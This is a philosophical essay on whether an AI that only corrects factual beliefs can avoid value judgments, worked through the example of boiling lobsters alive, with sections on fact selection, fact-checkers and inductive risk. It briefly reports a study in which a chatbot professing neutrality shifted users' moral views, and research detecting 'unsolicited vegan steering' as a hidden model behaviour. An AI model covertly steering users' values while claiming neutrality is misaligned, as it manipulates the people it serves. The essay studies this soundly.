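# Value judgments in an AI that only corrects facts: choosing, weighing and framing morally relevant facts

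## The proposal: improving moral views by correcting facts

A fact-correcting AI tries to improve people's moral views only by correcting their factual beliefs. It adds no moral principles of its own and does not try to change the user's principles. The idea is part of a literature on using AI to make people morally better, written mostly by philosophers and mostly in the last decade or so. Other designs in this literature include advisors that recommend an option, coaches that take a user through a series of moral questions, and Socratic programs that challenge a user's reasons. Unlike a fact-correcting AI, most of these designs give the AI a role in moral reasoning.

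### A moral conclusion and its two premises

Take the sentence "Lobsters cannot feel pain, so boiling them alive is not wrong." It contains one premise and a conclusion, and the conclusion does not follow from that premise alone. Something has to connect pain with wrongness. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Moral premise: boiling an animal alive is wrong only if the animal can feel pain.
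2. Factual premise: lobsters cannot feel pain.
3. Conclusion: boiling lobsters alive is not wrong.

Biologists can investigate the factual premise, but no experiment on lobsters bears on the moral premise, which concerns what makes an act wrong. The moral premise also makes lobster pain relevant to the argument. A fact is morally relevant if, given some moral principle, it counts for or against a moral conclusion. Someone who thinks human beings may treat animals however they like has no principle that gives lobster pain any weight.

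The evidence weighs against the factual premise. LSE's *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), by a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, drew on more than 300 scientific studies. Sentience here means the capacity to have feelings, such as pain. In The Conversation's *Octopus, crabs and lobsters feel pain*, the team reported "strong and diverse evidence of sentience" in both groups, and the UK Parliament later recognised them as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. A fact-correcting AI would presumably tell the speaker about this.

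Correcting the factual premise removes the support for the conclusion, but it does not prove that boiling lobsters is wrong. The moral premise contains "only if", so it makes pain necessary for wrongness but leaves open whether pain is sufficient. To conclude that boiling lobsters alive is wrong, the speaker needs a further principle, perhaps that causing an animal serious pain is wrong when a less painful way of killing it exists.

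Many people may hold such a principle already. FoodNavigator's *Why live boiling crustaceans is set to be banned in the UK* (2026) cites a YouGov poll in which 65% of UK consumers opposed live boiling. That figure does not separate people's moral views from their factual beliefs. Someone outside the 65% may doubt that lobsters feel pain, or may believe that they do and not mind. A fact-correcting AI could correct only the doubters, since the others already believe that lobsters feel pain.

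Governments, too, can accept a fact without changing the practice. According to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025), the UK government first held that the 2022 Act would change nothing for restaurants, and it did not acknowledge until December 2025 that boiling lobsters alive is illegal. In July 2026 the Animal Law Foundation, which had campaigned on the issue, was still writing to the Welsh Government about what recognising sentience means for killing crabs and lobsters. The letter appears in UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026).

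### The circularity problem

An AI could in principle correct the moral premise as well, but its own moral sense would come largely from people. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes an early and simple case, a system called Delphi. Its developers took a bottom-up approach, training a language model on many people's moral opinions so that it could predict how people would judge a situation such as "helping a friend". Later chatbots learn in more complicated ways, and some developers also train them on written principles. But people wrote those principles, as well as most of the text that the models learned from earlier.

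Suppose most of the people who produced the training data saw nothing wrong with live boiling, so the AI learns to approve of it. A user with doubts asks about it and takes the AI's approval as a second opinion, but the AI is repeating the opinion of the user's own society. The circularity problem is the worry that an AI whose moral sense came from people cannot independently check or improve people's morality. Pooling many judgments helps with mistakes that differ from person to person, since they tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help with mistakes that nearly everyone shares, the kind a moral reformer would most like to find. *Bounded Morality* (2026) argues similarly, in computational terms, that if human morality reflects the limits of human cognition, an AI that directly imitates human judgments risks reproducing those limits.

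One possible solution is an AI that detects moral facts directly rather than through human opinion. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), which discusses work on moral advisors, calls this a "moral microscope" and reports an objection from the philosophers Klincewicz and Frank. Without a reliable way to find out what is right and wrong, such an AI may mistake bias for moral fact. It would then give misleading advice, and users would have no obvious way to notice.

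Factual beliefs look more promising. An AI's beliefs about lobster pain also come from people, since human researchers wrote the papers. But the papers can be checked against how the animals behave and how their nervous systems work, and a sceptical laboratory can repeat the experiments without deciding whether boiling lobsters is wrong. So if an AI corrects only the factual premise, its own second-hand moral sense apparently never enters the argument. The only moral principle in the argument is the user's, and the user reaches a better-informed conclusion.

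In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) distinguish three kinds of moral failure using the example of Flora, who is choosing lunch and cares about animals and the environment. Flora may fail to act on her values. She may misjudge what her values require because she has a false belief about whether fish can suffer as much as farm animals or about the carbon footprint of local beef. Or her core values may themselves be mistaken. A fact-correcting AI addresses the false beliefs about fish and beef. It does not help with weakness of will, and if Flora gave animal suffering no weight, she could accept every correction and still order chicken.

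### How much moral error is factual

The proposal is useful only if much moral error comes from false beliefs about the world. For example, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall held in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) that Americans were largely unaware of the information they needed to judge the death penalty, and that with better information they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) cite a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar as confirming this "Marshall Hypothesis" and propose extending the study's method. Researchers would give survey participants different amounts of information about a question such as who should receive a donated kidney, measure how their judgments shift, and train an AI to predict what a person would judge if they knew the relevant facts. The stated purpose of the proposal is to help people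 apply their own standards.

In *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007), the philosopher Allen Buchanan examined coercive negative eugenics, the use of state power to stop supposedly unfit people from having children. As one participant in a University at Buffalo discussion of the article reconstructed his view, societies did take rights into account but discounted them for bogus reasons that bogus experts supplied. This differs from the familiar diagnosis that the eugenicists had bad moral principles and sacrificed individual rights to the good of society.

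The argument for sterilization fits the two-premise pattern. Its moral premise might be that the state may restrict a person's liberty to prevent grave harm to others. Its factual premise would be that "feeble-mindedness", crime and poverty run in families by heredity and threaten to overwhelm society. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned this way when the Supreme Court upheld the sterilization of Carrie Buck in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), comparing the operation to compulsory vaccination. Many people who find the ruling appalling accept compulsory vaccination, so they share something like its moral premise, but they can reject the argument by denying its factual premise. Leaving the factual errors uncorrected did great harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some US states did not officially end the involuntary sterilization of "feeble-minded" women until the 1970s, and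 California had the highest rate.

Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, argued that because people depend on others for most of what they believe, whoever spreads false factual beliefs can turn a decent person's moral powers to bad ends. Buchanan called this the "subversion of morality" and complained that practical ethicists had little to offer against it because they concentrated almost exclusively on finding sound principles.

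In *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, Forst (2021) raises a serious objection to Buchanan's later claim that people can have a firm grasp of the correct principles of justice and still stand in the way of justice because of false factual beliefs. Forst asks how firm that grasp can be in someone who is blind to the realities of injustice. If people believe that the poor are defective because the belief excuses contempt they already feel, an AI that refutes the belief leaves the contempt in place, and they may adopt another belief to excuse it. Eugenics gives this worry some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the people sterilized by Californian institutions included women considered to be bad mothers, which is a judgment of the women rather than a finding about heredity.

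There is little evidence on whether correcting facts improves the moral views of whole societies. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell hold that when people form accurate beliefs, they tend to notice inconsistencies in their moral views and reason their way towards greater equality and inclusion. These beliefs are about what a group is like (women can excel in high-status roles) or how others treat it (farmers treat animals in factory farms horribly). In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) reviewed the evidence for this theory. They found three papers cited for the claim that such reasoning changes people's moral opinions. All three were about how the order of hypothetical trolley dilemmas affects people's answers, and none tested the theory's mechanism. They conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. This does not show that factual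 correction fails. Eugenics is good evidence that false beliefs can help sustain a terrible policy, but we don't know how often people give up a moral view when the false belief behind it is corrected.

### The artificial moral advisor

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) presents the best-known design in which the user provides the values and a machine provides the facts. The user enters moral criteria, which can be values, goals or principles, such as concern for animal welfare. A user who cannot state any could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out a set of rules from the answers. The software then gathers information from the environment, organises it according to the user's criteria, and ranks the options by how well they fit, recommending the best one.

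In one of their everyday examples, someone wants to recycle a cup but does not know what it is made of or where the contents of a given bin end up. In another, someone wants eggs from hens that really range freely but has only the picture on the box to go by. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, add a donor who gives to a charity without knowing how it uses the money. Each of these people has sound values but lacks the information needed to act on them.

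Giubilini and Savulescu present the advisor as related to the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". In Firth's theory, calling an act right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. This observer knows all non-ethical facts and can hold them in mind at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise like a normal human being. The advisor would also be dispassionate and consistent, and it would be disinterested unless the user instructs it otherwise. Unlike Firth's observer, it would not resemble a normal human being, though its user would be one.

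The large differences concern knowledge and authority. Firth gave the observer every non-ethical fact, not just the morally relevant ones, because deciding which facts are relevant requires some idea of what morality is, and that was what Firth was trying to define. Software cannot handle every fact, so it needs a criterion of relevance, which Giubilini and Savulescu take from the user's values. As they say, advisors working for different users would therefore gather different facts. Firth's observer also gives one verdict for everybody, whereas the advisor's verdicts are conditional, such as "if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant."

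Besides correcting facts, the advisor issues recommendations. Its designers would add "moral filters", basic constraints chosen with the help of moral experts, so that it never advises anyone to kill or steal. They concede that the design is still partly circular, since the user assesses the advisor's answers by the same moral criteria that went into them. A fact-correcting AI keeps the information gathering but drops the filters and the recommendations. The full design remains influential. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* treats it as the founding model for advisory systems and sets out to build one from several language models working together.

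### Four steps, two kinds of value

When a person says that lobsters cannot feel pain, an AI has to do at least four things to correct that factual premise.

1. Pick a claim. The speaker has stated one factual belief but may hold others that bear on the conclusion, for example that a kitchen has no practical alternative to boiling. FoodNavigator lists electrical stunning among several. The AI could raise that fact, or the evidence about pain, or both.
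2. Judge the evidence. Nobody can observe a lobster's pain directly, and the LSE team warn in The Conversation against the tempting thought that avoiding injury is all one needs to look for. The AI has to settle how strong the evidence must be before it contradicts the user, knowing that it could be wrong either way (philosophers call this inductive risk).
3. Word the correction. "Lobsters feel pain", "lobsters very probably feel pain" and "a review found strong evidence that lobsters are sentient" could all come from an honest reader of the same review. They will not strike the user in the same way.
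4. Arrange it with other facts. The AI might go on to mention that Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand already prohibit live boiling. It might mention instead that crustaceans are complicated and sometimes expensive to kill humanely, as the UK Human Rights Blog remarks. Both are true, and something has to come first.

The arrangement can matter a good deal. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while shifting people's ratings of how immoral an event was. To make an event seem worse, the chatbot was to use questions and comparisons to emphasize such things as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and neglected alternatives, without judging the user. The result shows that a machine can change people's moral views while professing neutrality. It doesn't show what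 an honest fact-corrector would do, because this chatbot was told to persuade and wasn't confined to facts.

Philosophers of science sort the standards that might guide such choices into two kinds. Epistemic values, such as accuracy and consistency, serve truth or understanding. Non-epistemic values are moral, social or practical, such as avoiding suffering or keeping a restaurant in business. An AI applies an epistemic value when it rejects a claim because the data contradict it. If it mentions stunning before cost because suffering matters more than money, it applies a non-epistemic one.

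Whether the AI can keep the promise to add no moral principle therefore depends on whether epistemic values are enough to guide it through all four steps. If they are, it needs no morality of its own to help a person reason from better facts. If any step also requires a non-epistemic value, that value must come from the user, the developers, or the human writing they trained the system on, and it may bring back the circularity problem.

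## Choosing which facts to raise

An AI that says only true things must still choose which ones to say, because there are more of them than anyone could read. It could truthfully tell a cook a lobster's weight, its price, the evidence that it feels pain, the name of the boat that landed it and the colour of the pot. Only some of these facts bear on whether to boil the lobster alive. All of them are true, so the AI needs a standard other than truth to pick out the relevant ones.

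The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Description as choice* (1980) that describing something means choosing a subset of the statements about it that may be true "on grounds of their relevance". Gasper (2007), in *Problem- and Policy-Analysis for Human Development*, links this to the philosopher John Dewey's comparison between inquiry and map-making. A sailor's chart shows depths and leaves out constituency boundaries, while a political map does the reverse. A surveyor could correct mistakes in either map, but more careful surveying can't settle which one to draw, because that depends on who will use the map and what for.

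Sen made such choices openly. *The Argumentative Indian* (2005) describes India's long tradition of public argument. According to *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023), Sen did not present this as the only relevant picture of India, and stressed it partly because others had neglected it and partly because it could support democracy and secularism. But a selection made for a good purpose can easily look like a claim about the whole. The 2023 article finds Sen's case strained in places, where it reads as if the emperors Ashoka and Akbar, whom Sen admires for their openness to dialogue, had been typical rulers.

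Where an AI stops adding facts can also change its user's moral verdict. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Someone is causing another person pain, which sounds wrong. The pain is a lawful punishment for a recognised offence, which sounds permissible. But the conviction was unjust, so the punishment sounds wrong again. Each statement is true, and each new one reverses the likely verdict. An AI that gave only the first two facts would leave its user approving of an unjust punishment.

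### Eight facts about killing lobsters

Suppose someone asks whether it is all right to boil lobsters alive, and the AI has room for three facts. It could choose from these eight:

1. There is strong evidence that lobsters are sentient.
2. A lobster dropped into boiling water does not die instantly.
3. A cook can stun a lobster electrically before boiling it.
4. A lobster that nobody catches can live for decades.
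5. Most people who eat lobster could stay healthy without it.
6. Killing a lobster humanely is complicated and sometimes expensive.
7. Lobster meat spoils soon after the animal dies, so cooks traditionally keep lobsters alive until the water boils.
8. In some harbour towns in Maine, families have fished for lobster for generations.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, would probably pick facts 1, 2 and 3, which suggest stunning the lobster first. A rights theorist who thinks sentient animals have a right not to be killed for food would pick 1, 4 and 5, which suggest leaving the lobster in the sea. They would consider fact 3 irrelevant, because a painless killing still violates that right. A defender of local fishing traditions would pick 6, 7 and 8, which suggest leaving the cooks and fishing families alone. None of these people has lied or stated a moral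 principle, but a reader who saw only one of the lists would probably lean the same way as the person who wrote it.

The utilitarian and the rights theorist both pick fact 1. The utilitarian picks it because sentience makes suffering possible, and then needs to know how long the suffering lasts and how to prevent it. For the rights theorist, sentience gives the lobster a moral standing that any killing, however quick, would violate.

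Even a fixed moral principle doesn't determine which facts belong on the list. Higher costs and lost livelihoods affect people's wellbeing, so facts 6 and 8 are morally relevant for a utilitarian too. To leave them out, a utilitarian has to judge that they matter less than the lobster's pain. That requires weighing a lobster's pain against a restaurant's money, and biologists can't say how much weight each should get.

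An AI that tried to rely only on epistemic values might pick the three facts with the best evidence behind them. This rule favours facts that are easy to observe over facts about what an animal feels, even though it sounds impartial. Nobody disputes that dead lobster spoils or that Maine families fish for lobster, whereas fact 1 rests on inference from behaviour and nervous systems, so the rule would favour the defender of tradition. Picking the facts that the user is least likely to know works no better, because those include irrelevant facts such as the name of the boat.

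A more promising approach is to judge relevance by the user's own values, as Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor does. This works best when someone defends boiling lobsters by saying that lobsters feel no pain, because that defense already makes fact 1 relevant. Someone who only asks whether boiling is all right has revealed very little about their values, and may care about pain, custom and cost all at once. The AI can ask what they care about, but then it has to choose the questions, and a question about animal suffering brings that suffering to mind much as fact 1 would.

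### Learning what to notice

People rarely consult a principle to work out which facts are relevant. Most adults who see a child crying in a shop notice the crying rather than the child's shoes, before they do any moral reasoning.

The philosopher Barbara Herman tried to account for this ability because Kantian ethics seems to presuppose it. An action passes Kant's test, the categorical imperative, if everyone could act on the agent's maxim, which is roughly what the agent intends to do and why. The result can depend on how the action is described. Vaccarino Bremner retells an example by Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply. He could truthfully say that he is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants. The test doesn't determine which of these descriptions he should use when applying it.

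Herman's solution is a set of "rules of moral salience". Vaccarino Bremner explains that these rules help people pick out the morally significant features of their circumstances, so they have something to apply the test to. People acquire the rules through socialisation and moral training, and the rules vary with culture and education. Herman insists that they are "not themselves moral rules".

That phrase offers a defence of the fact-correcting AI. If rules of salience are not moral rules, the AI could use them to choose facts and still keep its promise to add no moral principle of its own. Taken literally, the defence works, but it narrows the promise, since the AI would still bring the results of a moral education to every conversation, and educations differ. In the lectures published as *Moral Literacy* (Herman, 1997), Herman compares moral competence to other kinds of literacy. Someone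 who can name and date the great nineteenth-century operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate, and knowing many facts doesn't make someone morally literate either. Herman adds that some of the values people grow up with come from "unjust or morally limited institutions". A child in a fishing family, for example, may learn to spot a frayed rope but never learn to notice how a lobster reacts to being boiled.

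Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, gives noticing a smaller role, as only a preliminary to practical judgment. A person who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to step in. This view would suit a fact-correcting AI well, because the AI could notice things and let the user decide what to do. Vaccarino Bremner replies that noticing and deciding are hard to separate, because seeing the scene as "bullying" rather than "teasing" already suggests that the right response is to intervene rather than laugh it off. The reply seems right about lobsters too. A user who learns that the animal in the pot is probably in pain has not yet decided anything, but has a reason to act that learning the price of lobster would not have given them.

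Philosophers also disagree about whether noticing morally relevant facts depends on rules at all. Tsu defends the particularist view that rules play no essential role in moral perception. This dispute matters little for a language model, since what it treats as important comes largely from people, whether or not a rule could summarise it.

### How well language models notice

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on what they call moral sensitivity, the ability to find the morally relevant features in unfiltered information. Each of their two experiments used 12 short stories. For each story, the models listed the relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a judgment and identified what further information would help. Lay people recruited online did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each story. Other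 participants, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then compared the answers in pairs.

The first experiment used vignettes from published research. Four of the six models identified the relevant features better than people did, and none did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

The researchers suspected that such vignettes are too easy because their writers have already selected the morally relevant facts. A typical vignette keeps only the details that obviously matter morally, describes them with verbs like "steal" or "save", and ends in a forced choice. Readers also expect a writer to mention only what matters, so they treat any detail that appears as significant. Users would expect the same of a fact-correcting AI, so if it mentioned stunning, they would reasonably infer that stunning matters.

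For the second experiment, the researchers took an unpublished collection of true-to-life stories, had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language, and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet (beta −0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek Chat (−0.14) did significantly worse than lay people at finding those features, while the other three models did about as well as people. Beta is a log-odds score with the human answers set at zero, so −0.35 means assessors would prefer Claude's answer to the human one about 41% of the time. Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features.

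That deficit is real but moderate, and the models were competing against hand-picked human answers. Its cause is also uncertain. The models may have seen the published stories in training but could not have seen the new ones in the second experiment, so some of the drop could come from that difference rather than from the buried features. For a fact-correcting AI, it matters more that the assessors were members of the public, who rated professional philosophers no higher than they rated lay people. The scores therefore measure what ordinary people find relevant. If most people overlook lobsters, a model that pointed out the lobster's pain might lose points.

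All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones look steadier. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting short, irrelevant emotional texts, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant texts reduced the probability that the small model Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral option by more than 30% on average. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, often showed no significant change.

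*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, a 2026 follow-up by Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about current systems. The team generated 1,000 vignettes and added distracting stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features with and without the added material, and the team measured how similar the lists were in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists about unrelated cases. The models often listed a different number of features when the material was added, but the content of their lists stayed mostly the same.

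Stability is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as the researchers point out, a model that gave the same generic list every time would score perfectly. They also favoured vignettes with the strongest moral vocabulary, so these cases were in a sense highlighted again. Somebody also had to decide beforehand which added details were irrelevant. GPT-5.4 wrote the additions, and two experts checked a sample of them. The experts agreed almost completely, which is reassuring for ordinary cases but doesn't help where a whole culture might be wrong about what is relevant.

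The models also had an easier task than a fact-correcting AI, because they listed every relevant feature they could find. A good model asked about lobsters in the same way might well list all eight facts, but a fact-correcting AI would still have to choose which three to raise.

### How fact-checkers choose claims

Human fact-checkers have made this kind of choice in public for years. Their first filter is fairly uncontroversial. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checkers*, the US fact-checking site PolitiFact asks whether a statement is rooted in a verifiable fact and does not check opinions. But this leaves far more claims than any newsroom can handle. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that the British charity Full Fact and similar organisations check the public claims they consider worth checking, not a random sample.

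Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, attacked the whole practice, objecting, among other things, that checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one and rate predictions of future events. They thought these habits came from assuming that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, took the attack to cover how checkers select statements as well as how they judge them. Amazeen replied that Uscinski and Butler had selected badly themselves, by drawing on outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. That reply weakens their evidence against fact-checkers, but it doesn't show that fact-checkers select statements well.

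Amazeen also appealed to checkers' tendency to agree with one another. Uscinski replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. Later data confirm that the agreement exists. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), Lee and colleagues compared 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes and, after some adjustments, found only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims.

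The small number of matches is at least as interesting, because two fact-checkers can agree on every claim they share and still leave their readers with different pictures of politics if they mostly check different claims. Wikipedia's *Fact checking* reports a similar result from Chloe Lim, then a PhD student at Stanford, who found that only 77 statements appeared in both PolitiFact's 1,178 fact-checks and The Washington Post's 325. Uscinski's doubts about shared bias concern the verdicts, so even if those doubts are unfounded, the question of how checkers select claims remains.

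Professional checkers mostly pick claims that turn out to be false. *Request a Note* (2025) reports that, of 1,320 statements between July 2024 and June 2025, PolitiFact rated 1,016 false or mostly false and 49 true or mostly true. Checkers have a decent reason for this choice, since readers usually gain more from learning that a rumour is false than that a dull statement is accurate. But that is a judgment about what benefits readers. A reader who took the ratings as a sample of political speech would conclude that politicians hardly ever tell the truth.

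*Fact-check? True!* (2026) extends the comparison to crowds and AI, using social media posts that users had asked someone to verify. Roughly half of these posts were accurate. Volunteers on X choose which posts to attach explanatory "Community Notes" to, and they judged the post not misleading in only 27.3% of their notes on this sample. Professional fact-checkers rated 8.0% of claims "true", but that figure comes from a separate collection of about 118,000 claims, so the comparison is rough. Grok, the chatbot built into X, did not show this tilt towards false claims because it answered whatever users asked.

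AI systems now also write proposed notes on X, but according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), human contributors still decide which ones appear. The AI helps choose which claims to address, and people can veto its notes. With Grok, the user chooses the claims, which looks closer to what a fact-correcting AI needs. But people ask about claims they already doubt, so someone who is certain that lobsters feel nothing won't ask whether they do.

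### Correcting only the errors that users state

A defender of the proposal could combine the two arrangements. The AI would respond without waiting for a question, but only to false statements the user makes. It would never look for other facts to bring up, so it would not need a view about which facts matter.

This rule removes most of the problem, because the AI would consider only the few true statements that contradict something the user has said. But some choice remains. Suppose a user asks how long to cook two lobsters and mentions that live lobsters are bright red, that the noise from the pot is the animals screaming, that they feel no pain, and that one of them died yesterday but will be fine to eat. All four remarks are wrong or at least contradict good evidence. Live lobsters are usually dark, they have no vocal cords, and one that died yesterday may make the user ill.

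An AI that corrected every error would be tiresome, and people would stop listening to it. Almost any sensible assistant would mention the dead lobster and let the colour pass, because illness matters more than colour here. That judgment rests on a non-epistemic value, though a very widely shared one. The remark about pain is harder. An AI that interrupts only to protect the user will let it pass too. Interrupting to protect the lobster as well means giving the lobster's interests some weight, which the user never asked the AI to do.

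Developers already have to take a position on this, and their positions differ. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models to give animal suffering real weight whenever animals are relevant to the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. The test prompts included the claim that shrimp do not feel pain. MANTA, a benchmark described in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), scores models on whether they raise animal welfare without being asked. By contrast, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) treats "unsolicited vegan steering" as a behaviour to detect. In its example, a user asks for a chicken recipe. A model exhibits the behaviour if it replaces the chicken or introduces an ethical stance on diet, but not if it only offers an optional alternative.

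A single factual sentence about how farms raise chickens would fall between these standards. A MANTA scorer might credit it, while someone looking for steering might see it as the start of steering. More research on chickens would not settle the disagreement, which is about when a person who wants dinner should have to hear how the chicken was raised.

The rule also assumes that the AI can tell what the user has stated. Uscinski and Butler's complaint about statements that contain several facts applies here. For example, "Lobsters are basically insects, so they can't suffer" contains a loose remark about classification, a claim about suffering, and an assumption that insects can't suffer either. The AI could answer any of these. Correcting the classification would be the most clear-cut response, since lobsters are crustaceans, but also the least useful, since that doesn't show whether they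 can feel pain.

People also hold beliefs they don't state, and they can lack information without saying anything false. Justice Marshall thought Americans lacked information about the death penalty. An AI that corrected only stated errors would have nothing to say to most of the people he had in mind.

To reach them, the AI would have to treat some omissions as errors, as fact-checkers already do. FactCheck.org labels a claim that is technically true but out of context "misleading" rather than false, according to the American Press Institute. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) points out that Community Notes can also correct a misleading post whose literal claims are not false. A user who concludes that lobsters feel nothing because they have no cerebral cortex is right about the cortex but leaves out the evidence of sentience that the LSE team reviewed, and most honest advisers would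 want to add it.

But every description leaves out nearly everything, as Sen pointed out, so incompleteness alone can't make a statement an error. Leaving aside omissions meant to mislead, a gap is an error only if the missing fact matters to the question, so the AI still has to decide what matters. In an argument about a ban on boiling lobsters alive, a restaurant owner might say that lobsters feel no pain, while a campaigner says, correctly, that they very probably do, but has never considered the families who live by fishing. An AI that corrects only stated errors would respond only to the restaurant owner. If it also tells the campaigner about the families, it has judged that their livelihoods bear on the ban, and if it doesn't, the campaigner goes on arguing without taking them into account.

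## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough

Once an AI has picked out the remark that lobsters feel no pain, it has to decide whether it knows enough to contradict the speaker. If it says that lobsters feel pain and they don't, it replaces a true belief with a false one. If it lets the remark pass and they do feel pain, the speaker keeps a false belief and lobsters continue to be boiled.

An obvious answer is that the AI should look only at the evidence. Philosophers of science call this the value-free ideal. It holds that non-epistemic values, such as moral and practical ones, should not influence which factual claims people accept, though they may guide what scientists study and what others do with the results. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces the ideal to philosophers who wanted to protect science from the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. They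 distinguished how scientists arrive at a claim from how they justify it, and tried to keep values out of the justification. An AI that met this ideal would need no morality of its own to judge the evidence about lobsters.

### Rudner's argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument against the ideal. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) Philosophers now call it the argument from inductive risk, and it runs:

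1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgments.

In Rudner's examples from quality control, someone who certifies that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should be much surer than someone who certifies that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered this.

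People had argued before Rudner that science involves values, for instance because scientists need them to choose which problems to work on. Opponents answered that choosing a problem comes before the science starts. A defender of the fact-correcting AI could similarly say that the AI uses values to choose which facts to raise, then assesses each claim neutrally. Rudner's fourth premise blocks this defence because it puts the value judgment inside the assessment.

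Critics have attacked the first and fourth premises. Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities instead. According to Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but held that only scientific values such as simplicity and explanatory scope should guide them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, whose role is closer to that of a fact-correcting AI.

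Levi's reply would suit a fact-correcting AI, since the AI could decide when to speak up without any view about how bad boiling is. But epistemic values conflict here. Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, quotes the philosopher William James: "Believe truth! Shun error!" An AI that contradicts users on slight evidence will tell them many truths and many errors, while one that waits for overwhelming evidence will tell them few of either. Valuing accuracy doesn't determine how many errors the AI should risk to convey one more truth.

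Magnus also considers two ways to avoid weighing the errors against each other, and both have problems. A scientist could flip a coin when the evidence leaves a question open, but any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence could be false, so the scientist would be flipping coins about everything. The scientist could instead wait for more evidence, but waiting has drawbacks too. An AI that waited would say nothing about lobsters until biologists had settled the matter, and the cook would keep boiling them in the meantime.

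### A formula for the threshold

The harms of wrong corrections and missed corrections determine where the threshold should lie. Let p be the probability that the user is mistaken. Let W be how much worse things turn out if the AI contradicts a user who was right than if it doesn't. Let M be how much worse things turn out if the AI leaves a real error uncorrected than if it corrects it.

If the AI corrects the user, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost (the average over many such cases) is (1 − p) × W. If it stays silent, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M. Correcting has the lower expected cost when

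(1 − p) × W < p × M

Adding p × W to both sides gives W < p × (W + M). Dividing by W + M gives the rule: correct the user when

p > W / (W + M)

Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that lobsters feel pain, so p = 0.6 for a cook who denies it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Whose costs | W | M | Threshold | Expected cost of correcting | Expected cost of silence | What the AI does |
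|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who worries most about the lobster | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Corrects the cook |
| Someone who worries most about the cook | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Stays silent |

Both people have read the same studies and put the probability that the animal feels pain at 60%. One thinks that minutes in boiling water would be terrible for an animal that can feel them, and that killing it another way is little trouble. The other thinks it would be worse to make cooks change their methods to prevent a pain that doesn't exist. An AI would contradict the cook if it worked for the first person and say nothing if it worked for the second.

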